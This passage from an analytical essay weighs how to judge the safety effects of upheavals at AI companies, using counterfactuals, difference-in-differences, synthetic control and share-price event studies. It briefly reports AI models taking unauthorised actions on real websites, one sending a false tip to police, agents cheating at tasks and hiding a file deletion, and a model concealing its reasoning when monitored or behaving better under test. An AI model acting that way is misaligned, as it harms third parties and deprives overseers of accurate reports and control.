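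Outsiders found some of the problems. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An earlier letter from Representative Casar's office noted that AISI had also found two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Then on 9 October Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting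 it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

### Giving every model the same test

Standardised tests avoid some of these difficulties. Every model gets the same tasks, so differences in use don't affect the results, and the tester looks equally hard for misbehaviour in all of them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

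OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google DeepMind's results varied widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal. Age doesn't explain all of the variation, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan dates six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6%. One model's score is therefore weak evidence about its maker's governance, since an observer might think Google fairly careful after seeing only Neon's score, or reckless after seeing only Flash's.

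Comparing successive models of the same kind would be more useful, as would learning whether a company knew about a bad score and released the model anyway. Testers can also run new tests on old models if the company still makes them available, which is a rare way to gather new evidence about the period before an upheaval.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is consistent with OpenAI's statement that after the Hugging Face incident it expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Another possible explanation is that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it, which would make its score too flattering. Blumenthal's letter notes that OpenAI had described an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable" and as showing signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Testers can also miss cheating. The US standards agency NIST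 cautions that its figures on cheating show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

### Measures that bear on governance

The record of 2026 is most informative about governance when it shows how a company handled an incident:

| Incident | Who found it | From start to detection | From detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | 2 days |
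| OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers, possibly after OpenAI | Unknown | More than 2 months, if OpenAI knew by June |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic: January break-in | Anthropic | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks |

**Time to detect** depends on how much a company spends on monitoring and whether staff report what they see, both of which management controls. It also depends on how easy the incident is to notice, which helps explain why OpenAI looks faster here. Average detection time can also mislead because it leaves out incidents the company never found. Anthropic made its own record look worse by searching harder and finding the January case. A fair comparison would therefore include the share of incidents that outsiders found first.

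Time to disclose is better evidence of a company's willingness to accept embarrassment. The observer has to choose the starting point in advance, because the Hugging Face disclosure came two days after the alert but about eight weeks after the first internal sighting. New York's 72-hour rule may lead to the same argument over when a company knew about an incident.

**Recurrence** comes closest to the definition of self-correction, since a company that has fixed a fault shouldn't keep having it. OpenAI's fault recurred on 8 July, after its first repair. Anthropic has tried to test for recurrence directly by simulating the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the fault remains, and Anthropic doubts how well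 simulated results carry over to the real internet.

When checking whether problems have recurred, an observer should date each incident by when it happened. The false police tip became public in October but dates from July, before Anthropic had made most of its changes, so it doesn't show that the changes failed. A similar incident in 2027 would count against them. But outsiders would have to hear about it, and at OpenAI the dismissal of two researchers who had worked on the breach investigation may make staff less willing to speak up.

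## What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete record of OpenAI's incidents would show only what happened after its upheavals. To know what an upheaval caused, an observer also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the upheaval. People who judged the November 2023 crisis had very different counterfactuals in mind.

### Two baselines

Less than two weeks after Altman's return, Scott Alexander considered Vollmer's Manifold question in Astral Codex Ten and found a case for each answer. Safety looked worse off than on the day before the dismissal. Altman had his job back, so everything was "back to square one", except that AI companies had turned against effective altruists and others who worry about safety. But without the dismissal, Altman might have taken control of the board, ended the nonprofit's role and run the company at full speed. Compared with that,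 a new board with at least a few safety-minded or public-spirited members looked like a gain.

Alexander thought the pessimistic case was much stronger, but suspected that the directors had taken the optimistic view. In a prediction market he discussed, nearly all the leading explanations of the dismissal were versions of the same claim, that the directors thought Altman was manipulating them to get rid of Helen Toner. If the traders were right, a struggle over the board had already begun, and the situation on the day before the dismissal is a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

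Whether the crisis improved safety can depend on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's safety score was 50 the day before Altman's dismissal and 45 after the settlement, and would have been 35 if he had taken full control. The crisis then lowered the score by 5 points compared with the day before, but left it 10 points higher than if Altman had taken full control. People using different baselines could reach opposite conclusions while agreeing on everything that happened.

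An observer who is unsure can combine the two. If Altman had a probability *p* of taking full control without the dismissal, the expected score without it is 50 − 15*p*. This equals 45 when *p* is one third. The observer should call the crisis a gain if they think a takeover was likelier than that, and a loss if they think it was less likely.

### Rules for imagining another history

It is hard to explain a single case without discussing events that never happened, though some historians refuse to discuss them. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments, a researcher who thinks one event caused another can only find similar cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or imagine this case without it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), argues that factual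 and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for such arguments in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through one by one:

- **Clarity:** state exactly what is different and which outcome it is supposed to affect.
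- **Cotenability:** make sure the imagined change is compatible with everything else the argument assumes.
- **Minimal rewrite:** alter as few well-established facts as possible.
- **Theory:** connect the change to the outcome through principles that fit established theories.
- **Statistics:** make sure those principles also fit established statistical findings.
- **Projectability:** use principles that have testable consequences in other cases.

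The standard example of a cotenability problem is the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because people would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to invent the car that early would also have invented railways. Fearon thinks the important question is whether removing railways would also change other things that affect growth, not whether railways were inevitable.

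The minimal-rewrite rule is the most useful one for the OpenAI case. Fearon expects specific decisions to satisfy it more easily than large causes such as nationalism, because leaders often considered several options and we can imagine them choosing another without changing much else. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) gives the example of Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election, which would have taken only a few different ballots in Florida. But a small change may not alter the outcome. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs and likely advisers and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too.

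Levy adds that predictions should cover a short period, because other events can intervene at each further step. He also warns that history may return to its old course. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser to President Kennedy, made this point about the attack at Pleiku, which many people thought had drawn the United States deeper into the Vietnam War. He compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would come along.

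### If the board had never acted

The smallest change that would have prevented the dismissal is one vote. Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, so if Sutskever had changed his mind a week earlier, the others would have had only three of the six votes. This is easy to imagine, since he publicly apologised within days, and it changes much less than supposing that Altman and the directors had always trusted each other.

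Sutskever's change of heart would not have removed the causes of the dispute. He had already written his memo, Toner and McCauley would still have distrusted Altman, and the three directors who had left earlier that year still had no successors. Another fight would probably have broken out by spring 2024, perhaps over who filled those seats. The directors might have dismissed Altman then, with better preparation, or he might have got his allies onto the board first.

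Alexander's optimistic baseline requires more than this. Altman would have had to win the fight over the board, decide to end the nonprofit's control and get the change past the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If these steps had chances of 60%, 70% and 40%, each given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be about 17% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4). The figures are invented, but the multiplication is a good reason to doubt any baseline that depends on several things going wrong.

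A milder takeover, in which Altman controls the board but the nonprofit keeps its formal powers, would have required only the first of these steps and been fairly similar to what happened. By March 2024 most of OpenAI's directors had joined after Altman became chief executive, and after the 2025 restructuring the nonprofit still appointed the company's board. If this would have happened without the crisis, the crisis changed OpenAI's governance less than either baseline suggests. Its main effects may then have been on the people who left and on outsiders, who saw how little power the old board had.

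### If the board had prevailed

Imagining that the board won requires a much larger change. The pending share sale and Microsoft's job offer gave the staff good reasons to revolt, so a scenario in which they stayed calm would have to change those too.

A counterfactual is more plausible if it changes something the directors controlled, such as whether they published their reasons on 17 November. Alexander didn't understand why they had put so little work into public relations. If they simply didn't think of it, this is a small change to history. If they kept quiet to protect the people who had given them evidence or to avoid a lawsuit, one also has to explain why that no longer worried them.

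Suppose the board's reasons for dismissing OpenAI's chief executive had persuaded half the staff to stay. OpenAI would have had a board that could dismiss its chief executive and survive, which would probably have made the company more careful for at least the next few months. But several hundred employees might have continued the same work at Microsoft, without such a board. The actual outcome therefore looks worse for safety at OpenAI than this alternative, but not clearly worse for safety across the field.

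People can easily choose whichever alternative supports their existing opinion of Altman. Levy calls such choices "counterfactuals of convenience" and recommends testing rival counterfactuals against each other by the same rules. Projectability is a useful check. For example, someone who thinks the crisis strengthened Altman may be relying on the principle that a chief executive who survives a challenge becomes harder to remove. A researcher could test that principle at ordinary companies, where many more chief executives have survived attempts to dismiss them.

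Working through other ways history could have gone is worthwhile even if it doesn't settle the argument. According to Levy, people who do this are less prone to hindsight bias, and so less likely to think that Altman was always going to win.

### Improvement that would have come anyway

A company's safety record varies from year to year, partly by luck. Crises tend to come when it is unusually bad, so the next year will probably be better even if nobody reforms anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores vary by about the same amount each year, a simple estimate is:

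expected score next year = average + *r* × (score this year − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between one year's score and the next, which is 1 if differences from the average last and 0 if they are pure luck. Suppose a company averages 60, falls to 45 and replaces its head of safety. If *r* is 0.4, its expected score next year is 60 + 0.4 × (45 − 60) = 54. The new head could take credit for a rise of 9 points that would probably have happened anyway.

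Chance is less of a problem when judging the upheaval of November 2023 than those of 2026. OpenAI's former directors said they were reacting to a long pattern in Altman's behaviour, which doesn't usually fade by chance. The break-ins of 2026 depended partly on chance, such as a setup mistake that left an internet connection open at Anthropic. If either company has fewer incidents in 2027, some of the improvement may just reflect unusually bad luck in 2026.

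### Subtracting what happened to everyone else

Safety might also improve across the whole industry, for instance because researchers find better ways to monitor models. Difference-in-differences is a way of removing such common trends:

effect = (company after − company before) − (peers after − peers before)

Suppose a company's safety score rises from 50 to 65 after an upheaval, while the average score of its peers rises from 55 to 75. The company improved by 15 points and its peers by 20, so the estimated effect of the upheaval is −5 points. The company can truthfully say it has become safer, even though the upheaval seems to have slowed its improvement.

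This estimate assumes that without the upheaval the company would have improved as much as its peers. An observer can check this only indirectly, by comparing the company with its peers in earlier years. If it had already been falling behind them by five points a year, the upheaval probably did nothing.

Subtracting the peers' change doesn't remove regression to the mean either. If the company that fell to 45 recovers to 54 while its peers stay at 60, the estimated effect is 9 points, though the upheaval caused none of them. Companies that had an equally bad year without an upheaval would be a better comparison. Economists have used difference-in-differences on nuclear power plants, where there are enough plants and safety records to look for close matches, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies.

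### Building a comparison company

If no single company is a good match, a weighted mix of several might be, which is the idea behind synthetic control. The researcher chooses weights that are zero or more and add up to one, so that the mix follows the studied company's scores as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect is the difference between the company's scores and the mix's afterward. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2020) explain in *Practical and robust t-test based inference for synthetic control and related methods* that difference-in-differences gives every comparison company the same weight, whereas synthetic control sets the weights from the data.

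The data can only choose well if there are enough of them. Here is an invented example with one score before the upheaval and one after:

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X, which had the upheaval | 56 | 63 |
| A | 64 | 80 |
| B | 44 | 50 |
| C | 56 | 60 |

A mix of 60% A and 40% B matches X exactly before the upheaval (0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 44 = 56). The mix then rises to 68, so the upheaval seems to have left X 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been. But C alone also matches X exactly beforehand, and by that comparison X gained 3 points. Scores from earlier years would show whether the mix or C had followed X more closely.

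The study that introduced synthetic control had 15 periods before the event and 16 comparison units. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a year before the crisis, and the Future of Life Institute's safety index doesn't go back that far. A mix of companies also can't match one that scores higher or lower than all of them. Abadie, who helped invent the method, warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) that applying it mechanically, without considering the context and the data, can produce misleading estimates.

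### A test that five companies can't pass

A researcher who finds an effect also wants to know whether it could be chance. The usual check is a placebo test, in which the researcher pretends that each comparison company had the upheaval and estimates its "effect" in the same way. If the upheaval really mattered, the effect at the company that had it should be among the largest. The p-value comes from a formula that *Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) gives:

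p = rank of the company's effect ÷ (number of comparison companies + 1)

With OpenAI and four other companies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5 = 0.20, which requires OpenAI to rank first. Researchers conventionally want 0.05 or less, which takes at least 20 companies. Even the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored would give 0.0625 at best. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that the test has no power when the threshold is below this minimum. The crisis could have halved OpenAI's safety score and the result still would not be significant. Researchers often raise the minimum further by excluding companies they can't match well.

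First place out of five would still be some evidence. If the crisis had no effect and was equally likely at any of the five companies, OpenAI had a 20% chance of coming first. If a large effect would have put it first 60% of the time, the result is three times as likely with that effect as without one. However, crises don't happen to companies at random. OpenAI's unusual board structure probably made a crisis like this more likely there than at Google, and it may also have affected OpenAI's safety work apart from the crisis. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that random assignment is implausible in most uses of the method, so researchers may have to interpret these tests more loosely.

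### Why AI companies are poor controls for each other

All these methods assume that the upheaval did not affect the comparison companies. Mendez's *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control* uses a study of tobacco control in California to illustrate how this assumption can fail. If Californians drive to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, sales in Nevada no longer show what would have happened without California's policy.

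Staff moves between AI companies cause a similar problem. If one safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, a difference-in-differences comparison of the two companies gives an effect of −2, because OpenAI has one fewer and Anthropic one more. But OpenAI lost only one researcher, and the field lost none. Jan Leike and John Schulman both made this move in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

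People who leave a company can also start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did. After the crisis, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence and Murati started Thinking Machines, where Schulman is now chief scientist. Using either company as a control would mean comparing OpenAI with something its own crisis may have helped create. More companies may also make the AI race harder to slow. Alexander notes that people who worry about AI safety generally prefer fewer leading companies.

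Shared shocks are harmless if they affect every company equally, because they cancel out in the subtraction. They become a problem when one company's upheaval or accident causes them, or when some companies react more strongly than others. Both seem to have happened in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a week later employees of competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet, and that the break-in seems to have caused alarm across the industry.

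akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day. Of 1,134 people, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, as Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported. Sutskever, Schulman and Leike signed from three different companies, alongside OpenAI's current chief scientist.

Staff reactions varied between companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, or the organisers may only have known more people there. Either way, an observer comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't assume that the alarm affected both equally and so cancels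 out.

The alarm also started at more than one company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces it partly to Anthropic, which in April described its Mythos model's ability to find security flaws and in June called for a way to coordinate a global pause. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. By the end of July each company was reacting to what the other had disclosed, so we can't use either company's behavior to infer how the other would have acted alone.

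Another reason for doubt is that the statement describes intense competitive pressure on companies not to slow down alone. If that is right, a cautious change at OpenAI could lead Google to speed up and take OpenAI's customers, and the comparison would make the caution look more effective than it was. Google could also slow down because it faces less pressure, in which case the caution would look less effective than it was.

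### Effects on everyone else

These spillovers spoil the comparison, but they also count toward whether an upheaval made AI safer. We can roughly include them by weighting each company's change in safety by its share of the total risk. Suppose OpenAI accounts for 30% of the risk and becomes 5 points less safe, while competitors accounting for the other 70% each become 3 points safer because the crisis frightened them. The net effect is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 3 = +0.6, a small gain. If the competitors instead became 1 point less safe, the net effect would be −2.2. Small effects on competitors can therefore outweigh a larger one on the company itself. Small effects from laws can too, because laws apply to many companies at once.

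Lawmakers noticed the incidents of 2026. On 4 August, Gottheimer cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But these politicians were reacting to what AI models had done, not to changes in who controlled the companies. The state sponsors had already written their laws, so their statement doesn't show that the incidents changed any votes.

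Crediting the 2023 crisis with any particular law is harder still. Fearon discusses Pascal's suggestion that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, which could make her nose a cause of the First World War. He thinks a cause should make the outcome noticeably more likely, not just come early in a chain of events. By that standard, someone who credits the crisis with a law of 2025 or 2026 should be able to show that the crisis persuaded legislators who would otherwise have voted against the law. Their letters and hearing records would be a good place to look for evidence.

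The agreements that California and Delaware reached with OpenAI in 2025 are a more promising case, because they concern the same board. The attorneys general supervise charities and would have had to examine a restructuring anyway, but the crisis may have made them insist on stronger powers for the safety committee. Drafts from the negotiations might show whether anyone cited the November 2023 crisis as an argument.

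The effect on competitors could be negative if, as some of the Manifold traders feared, companies became wary of powerful boards. An observer could compare the powers of boards at AI companies founded before and after November 2023. Weaker boards at the newer companies would support that fear, but Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines would be unusual cases because their founders had taken part in the crisis.

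## What share-price event studies can and cannot show

With so few AI companies to compare, it is hard to tell an upheaval's effect from chance. A company with listed shares is easier to study because its daily returns show how much its share price normally moves. Financial economists use these returns in event studies, which estimate how an event changed a company's value by comparing the shares' actual return with the return expected without the event. The method is common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu's *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) counts 305 articles that refer to it in two leading finance journals since 2010.

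### The method step by step

1. **Choose the event and the window.** The event is the moment investors learned the news, and the window is the period over which to measure their reaction, often one to five trading days.
2. **Estimate the share's normal link to the market.** Using perhaps 120 earlier trading days, fit the line R = a + b × market return. Here R is the share's daily return, a is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly it follows the market.
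3. **Subtract the prediction.** The abnormal return is the actual return minus (a + b × market return).
4. **Add up the abnormal returns** over the window.
5. **Compare the total with ordinary variation.** The standard test divides the total by s × √m, where s is the standard deviation of the abnormal returns on the earlier days and m is the number of days in the window. If returns follow a bell curve, chance alone gives a result beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

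### Microsoft on 17 November 2023

OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023. The nearest substitute was Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into many of its products. On the day of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's shares fell 1.7%, a loss of nearly $47 billion (Robison, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, 2023), while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.13% (Quartz, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 11/17/2023*, 2023). The following Monday, after Microsoft said it would hire Altman, its shares rose 2.1% and the index rose 0.74% (Quartz, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 11/20/2023*, 2023).

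Assume that Microsoft normally has a = 0 and b = 1.2, and that its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2% a day:

| | Friday 17 November | Monday 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | −1.70% | +2.10% |
| Expected return (1.2 × market return) | +0.15% | +0.89% |
| Abnormal return | −1.85% | +1.21% |

Friday's fall is 1.54 standard deviations (1.85 ÷ 1.2), too small to pass the test. On these assumptions, Microsoft would have an abnormal return at least this large, up or down, about one day in eight. The abnormal return over both days totals only −0.64%, so Microsoft had recovered most of the loss by Monday evening. On Wednesday, when Altman's return was announced, Microsoft gained 1.3% against the market's 0.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street ends higher ahead of Thanksgiving* (2023).

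Whether Friday's fall passes the test depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 1.2%. It would pass if the true figure were below about 0.94%. StatMuse's *microsoft stock price april 2023 chart* gives closing prices for the ten trading days from 17 to 28 April 2023, which allow a rough check. The nine daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.9%, mostly because the shares jumped 7.2% after Microsoft reported its quarterly results. Without that day and the next, the figure is 1.0%. These returns include the market's own movements, so the assumption of 1.2% is reasonable but far from certain. The shares also fell 2.3% on one of those days, more than they did when OpenAI dismissed Altman.

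A shorter window gives a much clearer result. OpenAI published the news shortly before the market closed, and Microsoft's shares fell from $373 to $367 within minutes, according to Jones (2023) in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. That is a fall of 1.6%. If "within minutes" means ten minutes, and the day's variation is spread evenly over its 390 minutes of trading, the standard deviation for such a period is only 0.19% (1.2% × √(10/390)), so the fall was more than eight standard deviations. Trading is often busier near the close, but the fall would still be well outside the normal range if the usual variation were three times as large.

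Jones's figures also imply that the shares closed at about $376 on Thursday and about $369.50 on Friday. They had therefore lost about 0.8% on Friday before the announcement. The dismissal clearly moved Microsoft's shares, but it accounts for only about half of Friday's fall.

### One company and one event

Microsoft is a weak case because it is one company with one event. A researcher who studies 200 mergers can average the abnormal returns, and most of the unrelated news cancels out. That averaging isn't possible with one company, which leaves what Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu call "insurmountable noise".

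The standard test also assumes that share returns follow a bell curve, which they often don't, because very large movements are too common. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, tried the test on American share returns from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performed poorly, both in raising false alarms and in missing real effects. According to Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, those data covered 3,050 companies and the test was often too cautious. In Microsoft's April returns, for example, the two days after an earnings report nearly triple the standard deviation, which makes an otherwise unusual fall seem ordinary.

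Gelbach and colleagues propose comparing the share's return on the day of the event with its own past returns instead of a bell curve. Wright (2009), in *Gelbach, Helland and Klick on Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, quotes their method for testing whether bad news lowered a share price. The researcher finds the fifth-lowest abnormal return from 99 earlier days. If the return on the day of the event is at or below it, the fall is significant at the 5% level. Microsoft's −1.85% would be significant if no more than four of the previous 99 days had been worse.

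This test handles only one day at a time and does not give an exact p-value. Nguyen and Wolf suggest a permutation test instead, in which a computer repeatedly shuffles the event days with the ordinary ones and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. With one event day and 120 earlier days, the smallest possible p-value is 1/121, or 0.008, much lower than the minimum of 0.20 when comparing OpenAI with four other companies.

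Neither test prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient window. Nguyen and Wolf analysed a day in May 2016 when a German newspaper reported that Fiat Chrysler might be barred from selling cars in Germany. The carmaker's abnormal return was −3.4%, and the p-value depended on how many days they counted around the report:

| Window | p-value (permutation test) |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.049 |
| 3 days | 0.298 |
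| 5 days | 0.065 |
| 7 days | 0.033 |

The result is significant over one or seven days but not over three or five, so a researcher could get either answer by choosing which window to report. Nguyen and Wolf also warn that no test on such a short window can distinguish news that lowers a company's value from news that only makes its shares more volatile. The dismissal may have done both, since nobody knew for a weekend who would run OpenAI.

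### When the prediction is wrong

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu are more concerned with the predicted return. A share's return may depend on things the formula leaves out, such as interest rates or investors' enthusiasm for technology. Much of the resulting error averages out across many events at random times, but not with a single event, where the error grows with the size of the market's movements that day.

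Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu use the example of the leaked news, on 21 November 2008, that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. An earlier study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that shares of banks with connections to Geithner did unusually well after the leak. In a simple comparison with other financial companies, banks that had appeared in his schedule gained an extra 2.6% over 11 trading days. But this was during the financial crisis, and those banks' shares normally moved much more with the market. Their average b (sensitivity to the market) was 1.43, against 0.83 for the other companies. When the market rose 6.5% on 24 November, that difference alone would have put them 3.9 percentage points ahead (0.60 × 6.5). When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu used synthetic control to build a comparison from all listed companies, the estimated effect fell to 0.4%, too small to distinguish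 from zero.

This error hardly matters for Microsoft on 17 November, because the market barely moved that day. If the true b were 0.7 instead of 1.2, the expected return would change by only 0.06 percentage points. The error could matter more on Monday, when technology shares did better than the rest of the market. *Nasdaq leads Wall Street gains as Microsoft hits record* (Carew and Khandekar, 2023) reported that the S&P 500's technology sector rose 1.5%. Relative to that sector, Microsoft gained only about 0.6%. But Microsoft was the biggest contributor to the sector's rise, so this comparison partly subtracts Microsoft's gain from itself.

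The weeks before the event are also an imperfect baseline. Quartz reported that Microsoft's shares rose for eight days in a row up to 7 November, helped by news about OpenAI. Including those days in the baseline would raise a, the share's "normal" return, and make Friday's fall look slightly larger.

Small errors also build up over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu calculate that an error of 0.1 in b can distort a three-year return by 1.8 percentage points. A chart of Microsoft's share price since 2023 therefore provides almost no evidence of the crisis's effects.

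### What investors noticed and missed

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, studied how news about OpenAI affected the share prices of Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, one worth $1 billion and another several billion, didn't move its shares much either. But Microsoft and Apple shares gained significantly when the companies built OpenAI's technology into their own products. Terada concludes that OpenAI mostly helps the big technology companies instead of competing with them.

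The result for ChatGPT is a good reason not to treat a lack of share-price movement as evidence that nothing important happened. ChatGPT set off a race among these companies, but a short window could not show effects that investors took months to recognise. The delay was shorter for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so a one-day window would have missed most of the reaction.

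A longer window may capture such a delay, but it also includes more unrelated news. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that Taiwanese AI shares did better than those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened as the window grew. Investors may have needed time to understand the news, but the gap would also widen if AI shares were rising faster than others anyway.

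### Profit is a poor measure of safety

Even a perfect estimate would only show how an event changed a company's expected value to its shareholders. Most of the damage in an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion (roughly Anthropic's value) could release a model that would add $10 billion to its value but carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would wipe out the company and cost everyone else $50 trillion. The expected loss to shareholders is $1.3 billion (0.1% × $1.3 trillion), so the release is worth $8.7 billion to them and the share price should rise. The expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion. The other numbers are invented, but the share price is a misleading measure of safety whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders.

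A rise or a fall can therefore accompany either more danger or less:

| | Danger falls | Danger rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Share price rises** | Better security stops a theft that would have cost the company its customers | The board stops resisting the release of a profitable but risky model |
| **Share price falls** | The board holds back a profitable but risky model | Experienced safety staff leave, and investors expect lawsuits |

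The fall in Microsoft's share price on 17 November fits both cells in the bottom row. Investors may have expected a stricter board to slow OpenAI's products, or feared that the company would soon collapse. Jones quotes an analyst, Dan Ives, who worried instead that Altman might have gone to Amazon, Google or Apple. The recovery on Monday fits that worry well. Microsoft became more valuable because it seemed likely to get Altman and many of OpenAI's staff, but we can learn very little from that about whether they would do the same work more safely there.

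In a more recent example, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet investors valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The price alone doesn't show whether they dismissed the warning. An investor who thinks Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion and sees no chance of catastrophe would pay the same as one who thinks it would be worth $1.44 trillion without a catastrophe but sees a 10% chance of losing everything (0.9 × 1.44 ≈ 1.3).

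### Too large a company, or too new a share

Microsoft's share price is also a poor way to detect news about OpenAI because Microsoft is so large. On the assumptions above, an abnormal return has to exceed about 2.35% in one day to pass the standard test. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, so the news would have to change its value by about $66 billion. The share sale then being prepared valued all of OpenAI at $86 billion. A governance change that made OpenAI 10% more or less valuable would have been too small to detect in Microsoft's share price.

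By 2026, investors could bet on OpenAI more directly, through futures that cryptocurrency exchanges offered on its shares before any stock market listing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that OpenAI's futures fell 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It cautions that this figure is neither directly comparable with returns on ordinary shares nor an estimate of cause and effect, because no expected return has been subtracted.

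Anthropic's shares could in principle provide a test of the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, but they began trading only on 19 November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that first day's gain, which came while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. With the Thanksgiving holiday, that leaves only five ordinary daily returns before the announcement. Even if the shares then moved more than on any of those five days, the p-value could not be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. A researcher could estimate normal variation from the months afterwards, but the delay might have changed what was normal. A fall in the shares would confirm that the delay was costly to investors, which would make the delay a better signal of Anthropic's intentions, but it would not show that anyone became safer.

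### Borrowing the method without the prices

The method of an event study is still useful for judging an upheaval by evidence other than share prices. The observer needs a dated event, an expectation written down beforehand, a short window around the event, and a fair test of whether the change could be noise.

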